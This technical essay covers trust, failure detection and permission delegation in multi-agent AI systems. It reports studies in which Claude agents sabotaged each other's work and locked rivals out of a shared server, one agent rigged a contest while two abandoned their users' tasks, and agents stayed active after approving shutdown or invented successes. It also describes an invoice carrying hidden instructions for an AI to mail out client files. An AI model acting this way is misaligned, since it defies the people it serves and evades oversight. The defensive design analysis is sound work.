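A card advertises what an agent can do. Ghumare compares the example prompts under each skill to product copy, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. A valid signature shows that the bus company stands by its claim to analyse journey times, but not that it does so well.

The orchestrator can find out more by setting a task to which it already knows the answer. If an agent gets a fraction e of such tasks wrong, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is

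P(pass) = (1 − e)ⁿ

A handful of tests can expose a useless agent, but not a slightly unreliable one. An agent that is wrong one time in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten tests. It takes 29 tests to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if the agent is wrong one time in a hundred. For a job with six bus routes, that much testing would cost far more than the job.

Another weakness of testing before admission is that the agent or its operator may recognise the test and take more care than usual. The orchestrator can reduce this risk by mixing questions with known answers into the real work, which would also reveal a decline in the agent's performance after it joins.

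A reputation score lets many clients share the work of testing an agent. It is most useful when those clients wanted the same kind of work as the new client. The bus company's agent may have earned its high marks by telling passengers when the next bus leaves, which is weak evidence that it can do other tasks. Scores are also slow to reflect changes in an agent. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without a mistake and its operator then switches to a cheaper model that fails half the time, its overall success rate will still be about 95% after another 100 tasks. A score that counted only recent tasks would show the drop sooner, but it would be based on fewer tasks.

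An orchestrator that accepts an operator's guarantee relies on the operator to have tested the agent. An operator that promises to pay for faulty work has a reason to do that testing. The guarantee offers little protection if the client can't recognise bad work or can't reach the operator afterwards.

#### Interests

The bus company's agent might be genuine and very competent but still work against the city, because the company would like the figures to look good. A test task would not reliably reveal this, because the agent could give accurate times for dates when the city has its own records and flattering times for the rest. A good reputation does not settle the matter either, because it comes from passengers asking for timetables, whom the agent had no reason to mislead.

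The company could guarantee that its agent has no instructions to favour it. But A2A doesn't let the city read those instructions, so the city could rely on the guarantee only if someone else, such as an auditor, could inspect them. A more practical approach is to ask for work that gives the agent less opportunity to favour the company. The orchestrator could request every recorded journey rather than a conclusion, and have its own analyst calculate the averages. The company could still leave out its worst days, so the analyst would need to check the number of journeys against the timetable.

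### When many agents have one owner

Groups that doubt individual members often poll several of them and take a vote, or collect ratings from many clients. Both methods assume that different names belong to different parties. In a Sybil attack, one party violates this assumption by joining under many names.

Suppose seven independent agents vote on whether the bus lanes worked, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is then right 87% of the time, because the agents' errors tend to cancel out. If one party adds four agents that always vote for the wrong answer, it controls well under half of the eleven votes. But the right answer now needs six votes, so at least six of the seven honest agents have to be right, and the chance of that is 33%.

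Invented clients can distort ratings just as badly. If 20 real clients give an agent an average of 3 out of 5, and its owner adds 80 invented clients who each give it a 5, the average rises to 4.6. The owner of a badly rated agent can also start again under a new name. If a group responds by distrusting every newcomer, it shuts out honest agents that have no history yet.

This is more serious the less an identity costs. A2A lets anyone with a web domain publish a card, and the owner of one domain can create many subdomains, each with its own card. Signing the cards hardly raises the cost, since software can generate a thousand keys in moments. If each identity costs c and the attacker needs k of them, the attack is profitable whenever the gain exceeds k × c, so with c close to zero almost any gain is enough.

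A registry can make false voters harder to add by checking who owns each agent or by requiring a deposit that the owner loses if the agent misbehaves. If the deposit were $500, the four false voters would require $2,000. That might deter a prankster, but not a company with a large contract at stake, and the $500 could keep out a student with one useful agent.

Another defence is to count owners instead of agents. If the orchestrator spawns seven reviewers, the register shows that they share a recruiter, and the group can treat their verdicts as coming from one source. For outside agents, someone has to establish ownership first, because anything on an agent's card can be false, including the provider's name.

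Agents with different, honest owners can still behave like copies of one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents built on the same model came online together to write a game, and 18 of the 30 independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. If seven voters share a model, always make the same mistakes, and are each right 70% of the time, their majority is also right 70% of the time. Checking who owns the agents would not reveal that they share a model, so a group that relies on votes also needs to know which model each member runs on. The standard A2A card does not require this information.

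### Two tests of trust between agents

In the same report, from August 2026, Anthropic tested how well its Claude models judge what other agents tell them.

In one experiment, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it could not see. It relied on four scouts, which were scripted rather than run by a model. Each scout's reports covered part of the situation and partly overlapped with the others'. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but because the reports overlapped, a lie would sooner or later contradict an honest report.

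Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple strategies. One averaged all the reports, including contradictory ones. The other dropped the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to the better strategy. As the lying became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy on the route decisions, while the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%.

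The other experiment used what psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also held facts that no other agent had, and these settled the choice in favour of the better one. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model. Most of the agents in a group voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, and in 17% to 36% with the other models.

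Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, because the margin on 400 episodes is at most about five percentage points. The other models did roughly as well as chance: four agents voting by coin toss would succeed 31% of the time if a two–two tie counts as a failure. Yet a single agent that had all the facts chose correctly in nearly every case. The agents could therefore weigh the evidence once they had it, and the problem was in the discussion, where they either withheld their private facts or gave way when the others seemed to agree. The AgentVerse agents that dropped correct answers after mistaken criticism had a similar weakness.

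#### Why more suspicion does not solve both

Training agents to be warier of one another could guard against the lying scout, but it would make the hidden-profile groups even less likely to listen to the agent with the decisive fact, which, like the scout, is a lone voice. Training agents to be more receptive would help both that agent and the lying scout. Anthropic makes this point about raising or lowering trust overall, and a simplified model shows why it holds.

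Suppose an agent accepts a report that no one else confirms with probability t, and that a share m of such reports are lies. The agent is right when it rejects a lie or accepts a truth, so

accuracy = m × (1 − t) + (1 − m) × t

When half the reports are lies, accuracy is 50% whatever the value of t. When a fifth are lies, the best policy is to believe every report, which gives 80% accuracy but lets every lie through. If the agent becomes more suspicious of all reports, it believes fewer lies but rejects more true reports. To reduce both kinds of mistake, it has to distinguish lies from true reports.

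The experiments suggest that an agent could do so by discounting reports that clash with independent observations, while taking seriously those that clash only with the prevailing opinion. The lying scout contradicted what other scouts had observed, whereas the private facts in the hidden-profile groups conflicted only with the conclusion that the others had reached. Mythos 5 did well on both tasks, which is a sign that a model can learn to be both vigilant and receptive, although Anthropic did not test whether it used this distinction.

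The method fails against a liar who lies only about things nobody else can see. It also fails against a Sybil attack. If the lying scout had entered under two names and told the same story under both, an honest scout who contradicted it would have looked like the liar, because the rule treats two contradictions as enough to identify one.

Anthropic set up the four scouts and the four discussants, and describes no agent joining or leaving during either experiment. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about newcomers, and a changing group would probably be harder. A listener needs several overlapping reports to identify a liar, and if the scouts changed every three decisions, the listener might never collect enough. A scout caught lying could also return under a new name.

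People rely on institutions in such cases. Anthropic's examples include reputation, which people risk losing if they manipulate others, and courts, which give less weight to testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents, it says, arrive with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". In the bus-lane task, the city can partly make up for this. If only the bus company holds the journey records, no other agent can contradict them, so the employee could have someone time the buses on a few unannounced days and compare the results with the company's records.

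## How agents leave a group

After the bus company's agent delivers its journey records, its work for the city is done, but it may still have a login to the city's shared folder. If so, it can keep reading the folder until someone cancels the login. Removing an agent from the list of members doesn't take back anything it received when it joined.

### Five ways to leave

An agent finishes when it returns its result. It withdraws when it gives up a task it could have continued, for example because its instructions forbid the next step. An orchestrator or a person can dismiss it, or it can run out of budget or crash. Every departure leaves four jobs: revoking the agent's credentials, handing over its unfinished work, preserving its log, and either stopping its subagents or having another agent take over their supervision.

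| Way of leaving | Credentials | Open work | Log | Subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing | Revoke after the recruiter accepts the result | Usually none | Store it with the result | Stop any still running |
| Withdrawing | Revoke at once | Pass it on with the agent's reason for stopping | Store it with the reason | Stop them, or let the recruiter adopt them |
| Dismissal | Revoke before telling the agent | Check it before anyone builds on it | Copy it before telling the agent | Stop them, as they may share the fault |
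| Running out of budget | Suspend until someone decides whether to add tokens | Pass on the partial result | Keep tokens back for a closing note | Stop them, or pay for them from another budget |
| Crashing | Revoke once the group gives the agent up | Find out which actions took effect | Recover it from storage outside the agent | Adopt those with useful work, stop the rest |

The order of these jobs matters most in a dismissal, because an agent that still has access when it learns of its dismissal could copy files or alter its log. Running out of budget takes some planning, because an agent that works to its last token leaves its successor only the raw log. An agent with 100,000 tokens can stop work at 95,000 and use the rest to explain where it got to.

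In current products, it can be hard to tell whether an agent has left. According to Anthropic's *Agent teams*, a Claude Code teammate that finishes its work sends its answer to the lead agent and goes idle, but keeps running and can still receive messages. The agents' rows disappear from the screen 30 seconds after every agent is idle, so a user could easily think they had left. If Claude messages a teammate that has stopped, the software can restart it within the same session and restore its saved conversation.

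The lead in these teams dismisses a teammate by asking it to shut down, and the teammate either exits or refuses and gives a reason. Allowing refusal is useful if the teammate is halfway through changing a database, but it makes a request unsuitable for removing an agent that is misbehaving. A person can stop a teammate without asking it. An agent's agreement to shut down is weak evidence that it has done so. One unconfirmed bug report on the website of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, describes agents that approved a shutdown request but stayed active, so the user had to restart the session.

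When a session ends, Claude Code deletes the file that lists the team's members but leaves the task list on the user's disk. *Agent teams* does not present the deleted file as an audit record, and anyone who needs one would have to copy the file before the session ends. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) calls for logs that agents cannot modify and cites research in which agents invented successes or deleted evidence.

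### Passing on unfinished work

Suppose the analyst orders traffic data from a supplier and then stops responding. The order may have gone through even though the analyst never recorded a reply, so a replacement that starts from the task list could buy the data again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists this as one of four common failures. Another is that a check made too soon can return the old state, so the replacement could look for the order, not find it, and place it again.

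*HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents that run a smart home, checks the state of an unresponsive agent's tasks before reassigning them. When an agent misses its heartbeats for two intervals, the root agent marks it as unresponsive and uses a log stored outside that agent to sort its tasks into confirmed, in progress and blocked. The root agent closes the confirmed tasks. It gives a task in progress to another agent only if that agent has the necessary abilities and can get a new lease, which is a permission that expires. Otherwise, the task waits for another attempt or for a person to review it.

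If the silent agent returns and tries to use its expired lease, the root agent rejects the command, and the returning agent has to catch up and ask for new permission. This prevents two agents from controlling the same device, but the group could still make the purchase twice, because the first order may have gone through before the lease expired. Before repeating an action that is costly to repeat, such as a purchase, the group also needs to ask the supplier whether the first order went through.

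### Orphans and how to cancel a tree

An orphan is an agent that is still running after its parent has stopped. In the tree of 364 agents described earlier, each agent has three children, down to depth 5. If an agent at depth 1 crashes, it leaves 120 descendants, but only its three children are orphans, since the other 117 still have a running parent. Someone who searched for orphans would find only those three, and stopping them would orphan their nine children.

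Some frameworks can cancel an agent together with every agent below it. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes two commands that do this. Aborting a subagent stops it and everything below it but keeps its storage, and the next call to that subagent restarts it. Deleting it also wipes the storage. The toolkit's register lists only subagents that currently exist, so after a deletion it has no record that the subagent ever existed. An operator who wants to investigate should save the logs elsewhere before deleting anything.

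Without such a command, an operator who stops agents one by one from a list may miss any that were spawned after the list was made. It is safer to remove the whole branch's ability to spawn agents first, then stop the agents, then list them again. Neither method can stop an invited agent. The city can cancel the task it gave the bus company's agent, but it can't shut down that agent or any subagents, because they run on the company's servers.

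Leases help with agents that a cancellation misses. If every parent has to renew its children's leases every five minutes, an orphan loses its access within five minutes, even if nobody knows it exists. An orphan with useful work to finish needs another agent to adopt it and renew the lease. The membership register should then add the new supervisor but keep the original recruiter, so that the lineage stays correct.

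### Why a silent agent may not be dead

According to Anthropic, a Claude Code teammate whose turn ends in an error from the model's API sends the text of the error to the lead. Other crashes produce no message, and silence is hard to interpret.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's 1985 paper *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* considers processes (running programs) that exchange messages, with no limit on how slowly a process may run or how long a message may take. A process then can't determine whether another has stopped or is just very slow, because however long it waits, a reply could still arrive. This is true even if the network eventually delivers every message.

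Fischer and colleagues proved that under these conditions no protocol can guarantee that the processes will agree on a yes-or-no question if even one of them may stop without warning. Whether to expel a silent member is such a question. Fischer and colleagues noted that the result doesn't rule out practical solutions, but these need further assumptions, such as a limit on how long a healthy process takes to reply.

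Real networks also lose messages. *SWIM*, a 2002 paper on group membership by Das, Gupta and Motivala, points out that a process whose messages keep getting lost looks the same as one that has failed. The paper cites a proof that no detector on a network without time limits can catch every crash without ever reporting a healthy process as failed. Most detectors are designed to catch every crash and keep false reports rare.

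Groups usually detect failed agents with heartbeats and a timeout. Each agent sends a message at fixed intervals, and the others treat it as failed if they receive no message from it for a set time.

In a hypothetical case, the analyst's harness can't send heartbeats while it waits for the model, and the orchestrator's timeout is 30 seconds. At 14:00:00 the analyst starts a model call that takes 45 seconds. At 14:00:30 the orchestrator expels it, revokes its access and spawns a replacement. The model returns a correct answer at 14:00:45, but the analyst can no longer deliver it. The replacement makes the same 45-second call, so the orchestrator expels it too. The orchestrator could keep replacing analysts indefinitely even though none of them has failed.

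A longer timeout avoids this but leaves dead agents on the list. If a share p of model calls takes longer than the timeout, an agent that makes 50 calls has a 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ chance of a wrongful expulsion. With invented but plausible values for p, the trade-off looks like this:

| Timeout | Share of calls that take longer | Chance of wrongful expulsion in 50 calls | Time a dead agent stays listed |
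|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1% | 39% | 30 seconds |
| 1 minute | 0.2% | 10% | 1 minute |
| 2 minutes | 0.02% | 1% | 2 minutes |

While a dead agent stays listed, its work is stalled and its credentials remain valid. A two-minute delay in removing it is long for a group that adds and removes agents every few seconds.

*AGNT2* (2026), a design for a blockchain system on which agents trade services, uses a small separate program to answer heartbeats within milliseconds while the model is still working. The paper puts the median model call at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds but the slowest 1% at 5 to 20 seconds or more, so a system with a three-second timeout would often treat a working agent as crashed. The separate program would have prevented this from happening to the analyst in the example.

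However, the small program can keep answering after the model has stalled. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) therefore uses heartbeats to detect crashed processes and a separate time limit to detect stalled ones. This limit can be long because the heartbeats already catch ordinary crashes quickly. The group continues without a failed agent if enough healthy ones remain.

### Letting members check on one another

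If every member sends a heartbeat to every other, a group of n agents sends n(n − 1) messages per interval, or 9,900 for a group of 100. Sending heartbeats only to one orchestrator takes 99 messages, but then the group depends on that orchestrator. SWIM avoids both problems. In each round, every member sends a ping, a short message that the recipient must answer, to one other member chosen at random, so a group of 100 needs about 100 pings and 100 replies.

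In each round, a given member has about a 37% chance of not being picked by any other member, whatever the group's size. If that member has crashed, another member therefore detects the crash after 1.6 rounds on average.

When a ping gets no reply, the sender asks several other members to ping the silent one and pass on any answer. These indirect pings help if the fault lies in the connection between the first two members. Suppose each message has a 95% chance of arriving. A direct check needs two messages and fails about 10% of the time even if the other member is healthy. An indirect check needs four and fails about 19% of the time. If the losses are independent, the chance that a direct check and three indirect ones all fail is

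0.0975 × 0.185³ ≈ 0.0006

or about one in 1,600. Indirect pings don't help with a member that is slow to answer everyone. SWIM therefore lists such a member as suspected first, and expels it only if no sign of life arrives before a second timeout.

A slow member can get healthy members expelled, because it may not process their replies in time and may then report them as failed. In *Lifeguard*, Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017) overloaded four of 100 machines running SWIM and got hundreds of false failure reports in which both the reporting machine and the one it reported were healthy. Some members also kept leaving and rejoining the membership list, which wastes resources if every departure triggers a replacement.

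A member that misses several replies can treat itself as the possible problem and wait longer before reporting that others have failed. In tests with 128 members, this reduced false reports from 339,002 to 5,193, while the median time to detect a real failure stayed at about 12.4 seconds. An orchestrator could use the same rule. If all its subagents seem to fail at once, its own machine or connection is more likely the cause.

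### Agreeing on who is in the group

In SWIM, members can have different membership lists at the same time, which can cause trouble when one agent has to take over another's unfinished work. If the searcher learns before the checker that the analyst has left, the searcher may start on the analyst's tasks while the checker is still sending corrections to the analyst.

Group communication systems, which date from the 1980s, prevent this with views. A view is a numbered list of members, and every surviving member receives the views in the same order. Suppose view 7 contains the orchestrator, searcher, analyst and checker. When the analyst stops responding, the longest-standing member acts as leader and proposes view 8, which omits the analyst. If a majority of view 7 agrees, the leader confirms the change. Messages have a fixed place in the sequence of views, so if one surviving member sees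 a correction before the analyst's departure, they all do. With a rule such as "the longest-standing member takes over open work", each member can then work out who takes over without further discussion.

From then on, the members reject messages from the analyst. If it was only slow, it can rejoin under a new number, so the members don't confuse its old messages with its new ones. If the network splits the group in two, the majority rule also allows at most one part to continue, so the two parts can't both appoint a replacement.

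However, a group without a majority has to stop. The 1985 result also implies that in some cases the members never agree on the next view. For a small group of LLM agents, a simpler option is to have the orchestrator's software number every join and leave in one log. This gives a single order with little overhead, but it fails if the orchestrator's machine does. Dadgar and colleagues describe a compromise in their own product, Consul, in which SWIM detects failures and a few servers maintain an agreed list.

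### What carries over to language models

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that LLM teams share with networks of computers. The members each have their own partial information, communicate by messages and work at the same time, and any of them can fail.

They tested the comparison with teams of one to five agents on sets of twenty small programming jobs. When software assigned the jobs in advance, the gains from extra agents generally stayed within Amdahl's law, a formula from 1967 for the most that s workers can speed up a task if only a share p of it can run in parallel:

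speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a departure slows the group. If 90% of the work can run in parallel, going from five agents to four lowers the maximum speedup from 3.6 to 3.1. If only 20% can, the maximum hardly changes. The effect also depends on which agent leaves. In the experiment, one agent received the whole chain of dependent jobs, so losing that agent would have stopped the chain.

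In other runs the agents claimed jobs themselves, so a faster agent could pick up work that a slow one had not reached. The median gap between the slowest agent in a round and the average fell from 2.6 seconds to 1.4. But these teams overwrote one another's files. They failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs, and the typical team was slower than a single agent. Assigning jobs in advance and reassigning them only after an agent leaves might combine the advantages, but Mieczkowski and colleagues removed no agents during their runs and leave fault tolerance to future work.

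They also say the comparison is limited because agents communicate in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, and an agent can fail in what it says while its software runs normally. In one run, an agent reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was blocked on a task that appears to have been its own. Heartbeats would have shown it as healthy throughout. *Towards an Agent Operating System* makes the same objection to classical failure detectors, which assume that a process is either working or has crashed.

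*MeshHeal* (2026) describes a detector for agents that are still running but doing poor work. The system scores each agent using reviews of its work. Because one low score may be chance, it averages each agent's shortfalls over time and isolates the agent if that average is large compared with the normal variation among healthy agents. An isolated agent can take a test to return after every ten tasks. As with a timeout, the thresholds are a compromise between catching bad agents late and isolating good ones.

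### Who may remove whom

SWIM lets any member start the removal of another. That is reasonable among machines with one owner, where a false report is probably a mistake. But an agent with its own goals could falsely report a rival as dead to get it removed.

Going by lineage, the authority to remove a spawned agent should belong to its parent or anyone further up the chain. An invited agent has no parent in the group. The orchestrator can end the agent's membership, as a convener can under the Open Floor Protocol, but only the agent's operator can stop it from running. Agents with equal standing have no authority over one another, although they may be technically able to remove one another.

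Anthropic tested such a case in the August 2026 report that also contains the lying scout experiment. Three agents running on the same Claude model had access to one server, and each had instructions to rewrite the program on it in a different language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model. None of the instructions the report describes gave an agent the right to remove another.

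With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others' changes were deliberate interference and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out of the server, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest were left unresolved. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were left unresolved, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflicting instructions and asked for a person to step in.

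Sampling error on 120 episodes is far too small to explain that difference. But the 98% describes only how the episodes ended, so it overstates the agents' restraint. In some episodes with Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out and later reversed the lockout. Anthropic notes that its most capable models often succeeded in locking others out before they made peace.

The lockouts were possible because agents had administrator access to the server. An operator could make them much harder by giving each agent an account that can change the program but not other accounts, though this would not settle whose instructions should take priority. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one of them, the agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. That agent won, and the other two gave up the tasks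 their users had set. A list of departures would show two orderly withdrawals, but not that the agents had decided among themselves whose instructions to drop.

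## What a recruited agent is allowed to do

An agent's authority is the set of actions that its credentials permit. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens it presents to other software. The three agents that fought over a server in Anthropic's test could lock one another out because their accounts allowed it, although nobody had told them to. Authority is separate from instructions and ability. An agent with a working mail password has the authority to send mail, even if it has been told never to use the password. A weak model with an administrator's login to the payroll system has more authority over the payroll than a stronger model without one.

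Instructions don't reduce an agent's authority, and an able agent can gain more, for example by finding a password in a shared folder. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue that instructions in ordinary language are too unreliable to be the only limit on an agent, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" is ambiguous and an attacker's text can persuade a model to disobey its instructions. They recommend using ordinary software to control which resources an agent can use, and instructions to guide how it does its tasks. If the system makes a directory read-only, even a deceived agent can't change the files in it.

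A user can also give an agent more authority than intended. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a grant as the part of a user's authority that the user delegates for a task, under stated conditions. If the agent's credentials permit more than the grant, the agent can do things that nobody approved, and the services it uses will have no basis for refusing its requests.

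### Three rules for a newcomer

Suppose an accountancy firm's agent can read a folder of client files and send email from the firm's address. It recruits another agent to add up what one client, a bakery, still owes. The recruited agent could inherit all the recruiter's permissions, receive some of them, or use permissions it already has.

| Rule | What the newcomer can do | Advantage | Main danger |
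|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Read the folder and send mail | It rarely has to stop for lack of a permission | An attacker who deceives any subagent gains everything the parent has |
| Subset | Read the folder | A deceived subagent can do less | It may lack something it turns out to need |
| Own credentials | Whatever its operator allows | It can use systems the recruiter can't reach | The group gains powers that the person who started it never had |

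Invited agents usually bring their own permissions. The city in the bus-lane example invited the bus company's agent because the agent could read journey records that the city could not.

A spawned agent can also have a credential in its own name, even if its permissions come from its recruiter. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a credential that a human owner issues to one named agent for a fixed period and can revoke early. The proposal separates ownership, which ties the agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which lets it act for a time. Separate credentials let a service distinguish ten subagents that would look the same in its log if they shared their parent's password. But issuing each credential by hand would be as slow as approving each spawn, so the owner would need software to issue them and would have to decide what that software may grant.

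### What two products do by default

OpenAI's multi-agent feature follows the inheritance rule for tools, since subagents share all the tools in the developer's request. However, the developer's program can see which agent called each of its functions, so the accountancy firm could write a check that lets only /root send mail. A check like this would not cover tools that OpenAI runs on its own servers, such as web search.

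OpenClaw comes closer to the subset rule. According to its documentation as of May 2026, subagents get the parent's tools, except those for managing sessions and the system. An operator can filter the list further, but the filter can't restore a tool that an earlier setting removed. An agent in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, also can't spawn an agent outside one.

OpenClaw is less strict about credentials. A subagent can always fall back on the main agent's credentials, and according to its documentation, OpenClaw doesn't yet support full isolation. At the accountancy firm, a subagent without the mail tool might still be able to send mail if it could run commands and reach the mail password. If the operator allows it, an agent can also spawn a subagent under another agent's identity. The subagent then has that agent's credentials, with the main agent's as a fallback,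 so it may be able to do things its parent can't.

### The subset rule, formally

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call the subset rule privilege attenuation. An agent that passes on part of its task should pass on only the permissions which that part requires. If P stands for an agent's permissions and N for what the task needs, then

P(child) ⊆ P(parent) ∩ N(task)

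which means that the child may have a permission only if its parent has it and the task needs it. If every parent follows the rule, no descendant can have a permission that the first agent lacked, however deep the tree.

The rule has to hold for as long as the child runs. If the accountant withdraws the parent's access to the folder, the child should lose it too. Withdrawing access is harder when an agent has two recruiters. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that records delegations as a graph and lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid.

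Tomašev and colleagues add that some agents may need separate permission to grant permissions. An agent can be good at reading invoices but poor at judging whom to trust with them. They suggest that in such cases a third party check the proposed transfer first.

N is the hardest part of the formula to determine, because what a task needs depends on how the agent decides to do it. The subagent could add up the bakery's invoices itself, or upload them to an analysis service. If the parent chooses the upload, permission to send client data outside the firm becomes necessary, and the rule lets it through. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to compare plans first. If A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set already granted, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

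A(π) ⊆ G

Only if it finds no such plan should it ask for more permissions, a simpler task or clarification.

### The client folder, step by step

The parent agent has permission to read the client folder and send mail. The subagent only needs to read the folder to add up the bakery's debts, so it doesn't receive permission to send mail.

Suppose one of the invoices contains hidden instructions for any AI that reads it to mail the whole folder to an outside address, and the subagent follows them. Under the inheritance rule, every client's files leave the firm. The subset rule prevents this because the subagent has no permission to send mail.

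The firm could narrow the permission further, to reading the bakery's subfolder for the next ten minutes. The subagent would then be unable to leak other clients' files. It should also have no web search, since a search query can carry a client's figures out of the firm as easily as an email can.

The subagent still reports to its parent, however, and the parent can still send mail.

### How a credential carries the limits

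A service outside the group has no way to detect who recruited whom. It receives only an agent's credential, so the credential has to contain the limits on what that agent may do and, ideally, the chain of agents that led to its recruitment.

Many web services already use OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a user's behalf at another. As South and colleagues explain, a calendar service can use it to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth, adds a token that identifies the user.

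An extension called token exchange (RFC 8693, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2020) can record delegation. An agent presents its token to the server that issues tokens and receives a new one, possibly with narrower permissions. The new token can include an "act" (actor) claim, which can contain another "act" claim. In the bakery example, the token would list the accountant as the user, the subagent as the current actor and, inside that entry, the parent as an earlier actor.

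The nested names record the lineage but don't restrict anyone. The server decides how far to narrow the permissions, and under the standard, services are to ignore earlier actors when deciding on access. The names are therefore more useful for a later investigation than for the service's decision at the time.

#### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

Macaroons, a type of token that Google researchers and others introduced in 2014, let the holder add restrictions without contacting a server. If K is a key known only to the service, and H is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, the signatures are

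s₀ = H(K, token name)

s₁ = H(s₀, "client folder only")

s₂ = H(s₁, "read only")

The parent holds the signature s₀. It computes s₁ and then s₂, and gives the subagent the token name, the two restrictions and s₂. The subagent can add a time limit by computing s₃ from s₂. It can't remove "read only", because that would require s₁, which nobody can compute from s₂. The service holds K, so it can recompute the chain and reject the request if the signature doesn't match or the request breaks a restriction.

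Tomašev and colleagues propose a token of this kind for agents. In their example, the token lets its holder read one project folder on Google Drive and do nothing else, and each agent further down the chain can add its own restrictions. This approach suits groups that spawn agents quickly, but it doesn't help if the child can get the parent's original token another way, as it might through OpenClaw's fallback.

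A restriction also works only if the service can enforce it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly. But the credential it then issues permits sending mail in general, so the mail service would accept it and deliver the summary to Bob as well. To prevent this, either the mail service or software in front of it has to check the recipient and content.

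Many tools offer only coarse limits on what an agent can do with them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Tomašev and colleagues criticise it for giving callers full use of a tool, with no built-in way to make access read-only. Zhou and Zhang, writing nine months later, still describe the permissions in MCP's authorisation standard as coarse.

#### Proposals and standards for agent identity

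South and colleagues propose three tokens. The first identifies the user and the second identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which authorises that agent to act for that user. It contains the limits on the agent, an expiry date and references to the other two tokens. A service can use the tokens to check who is acting, for whom and within what limits.

They also suggest a way to pass limits between agents that belong to different organisations. Suppose Alice, a project management agent, asks Bob, an accounting agent, for financial data. Bob replies by spelling out the permission as it understands it, such as read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions. Either Alice or the user approves this version, and the system logs it. The exchange would expose an honest misunderstanding, but Alice still depends on Bob's side to enforce the agreed limits.

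South and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal, users may have to sign in separately for each service, and the company that verifies identities could track what an agent does across all of them. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a term of a contract rather than consent stored in a token. It aims to add chains of delegation to an organisation's existing access rules without rewriting those rules.

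Official guidance is at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper lists OAuth, OpenID Connect and MCP among the standards a project might use. NIST also asks how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf.

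The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In November 2026, NCCoE was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which had a summary of those already received but did not yet list the practice guide that NIST plans to produce. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.) The initial project would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it could help the accountancy firm with its subagents sooner than it helps the city with the bus company's agent.

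### Harmless permissions that combine

Suppose the firm's agent spawns a reader, which can only read the client folder, and a mailer, which can only send mail. Each satisfies the subset rule, and neither can leak a file alone. But they can leak one together if the reader can get text to the mailer, whether directly, through a shared file, or through a third agent that passes messages on.

In a group that recruits at runtime, this danger can appear without any change to an existing member's permissions. If the mailer joins a group that already includes the reader, checking the mailer alone won't reveal the problem. The check has to cover the mailer together with every agent it can communicate with. A cautious method is to treat all the connected agents as one agent with all their permissions, and ask whether anyone would approve that agent.

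Spawned agents' combined permissions can't exceed those of the first agent. The firm's agent could already read files and send mail, so the reader and the mailer give the group no new power, but they do undo the benefit of separating the two permissions. The outcome is worse if the first agent can read files but not send mail and invites an outside agent that can send it, because the group can then mail out the files' contents, which neither agent could do alone.

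Permissions with a quantity attached can add up to more than the first agent had. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent may buy one item and recruits two purchasing agents, each of which may also buy one. Both stay within their parent's limit, yet together they can buy two. If Q is the parent's limit and qᵢ is what child i may buy, the subset rule checks that each qᵢ ≤ Q, whereas the user needs

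q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≤ Q

Enforcing this requires a shared record. Before buying, an agent has to check what remains and make a reservation in a single step, so that two agents can't both claim the last item. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that makes such a reservation before it issues a credential for one transaction. The protocol checks agents against the same record of authority that an organisation uses for its human staff.

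Retries make an agent's actions harder to count. Ordinary software can label every attempt at a purchase with the same number so that the shop can recognise duplicates. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after a timeout, for example by splitting the order or using a different tool, and the new attempt may then not match the old one.

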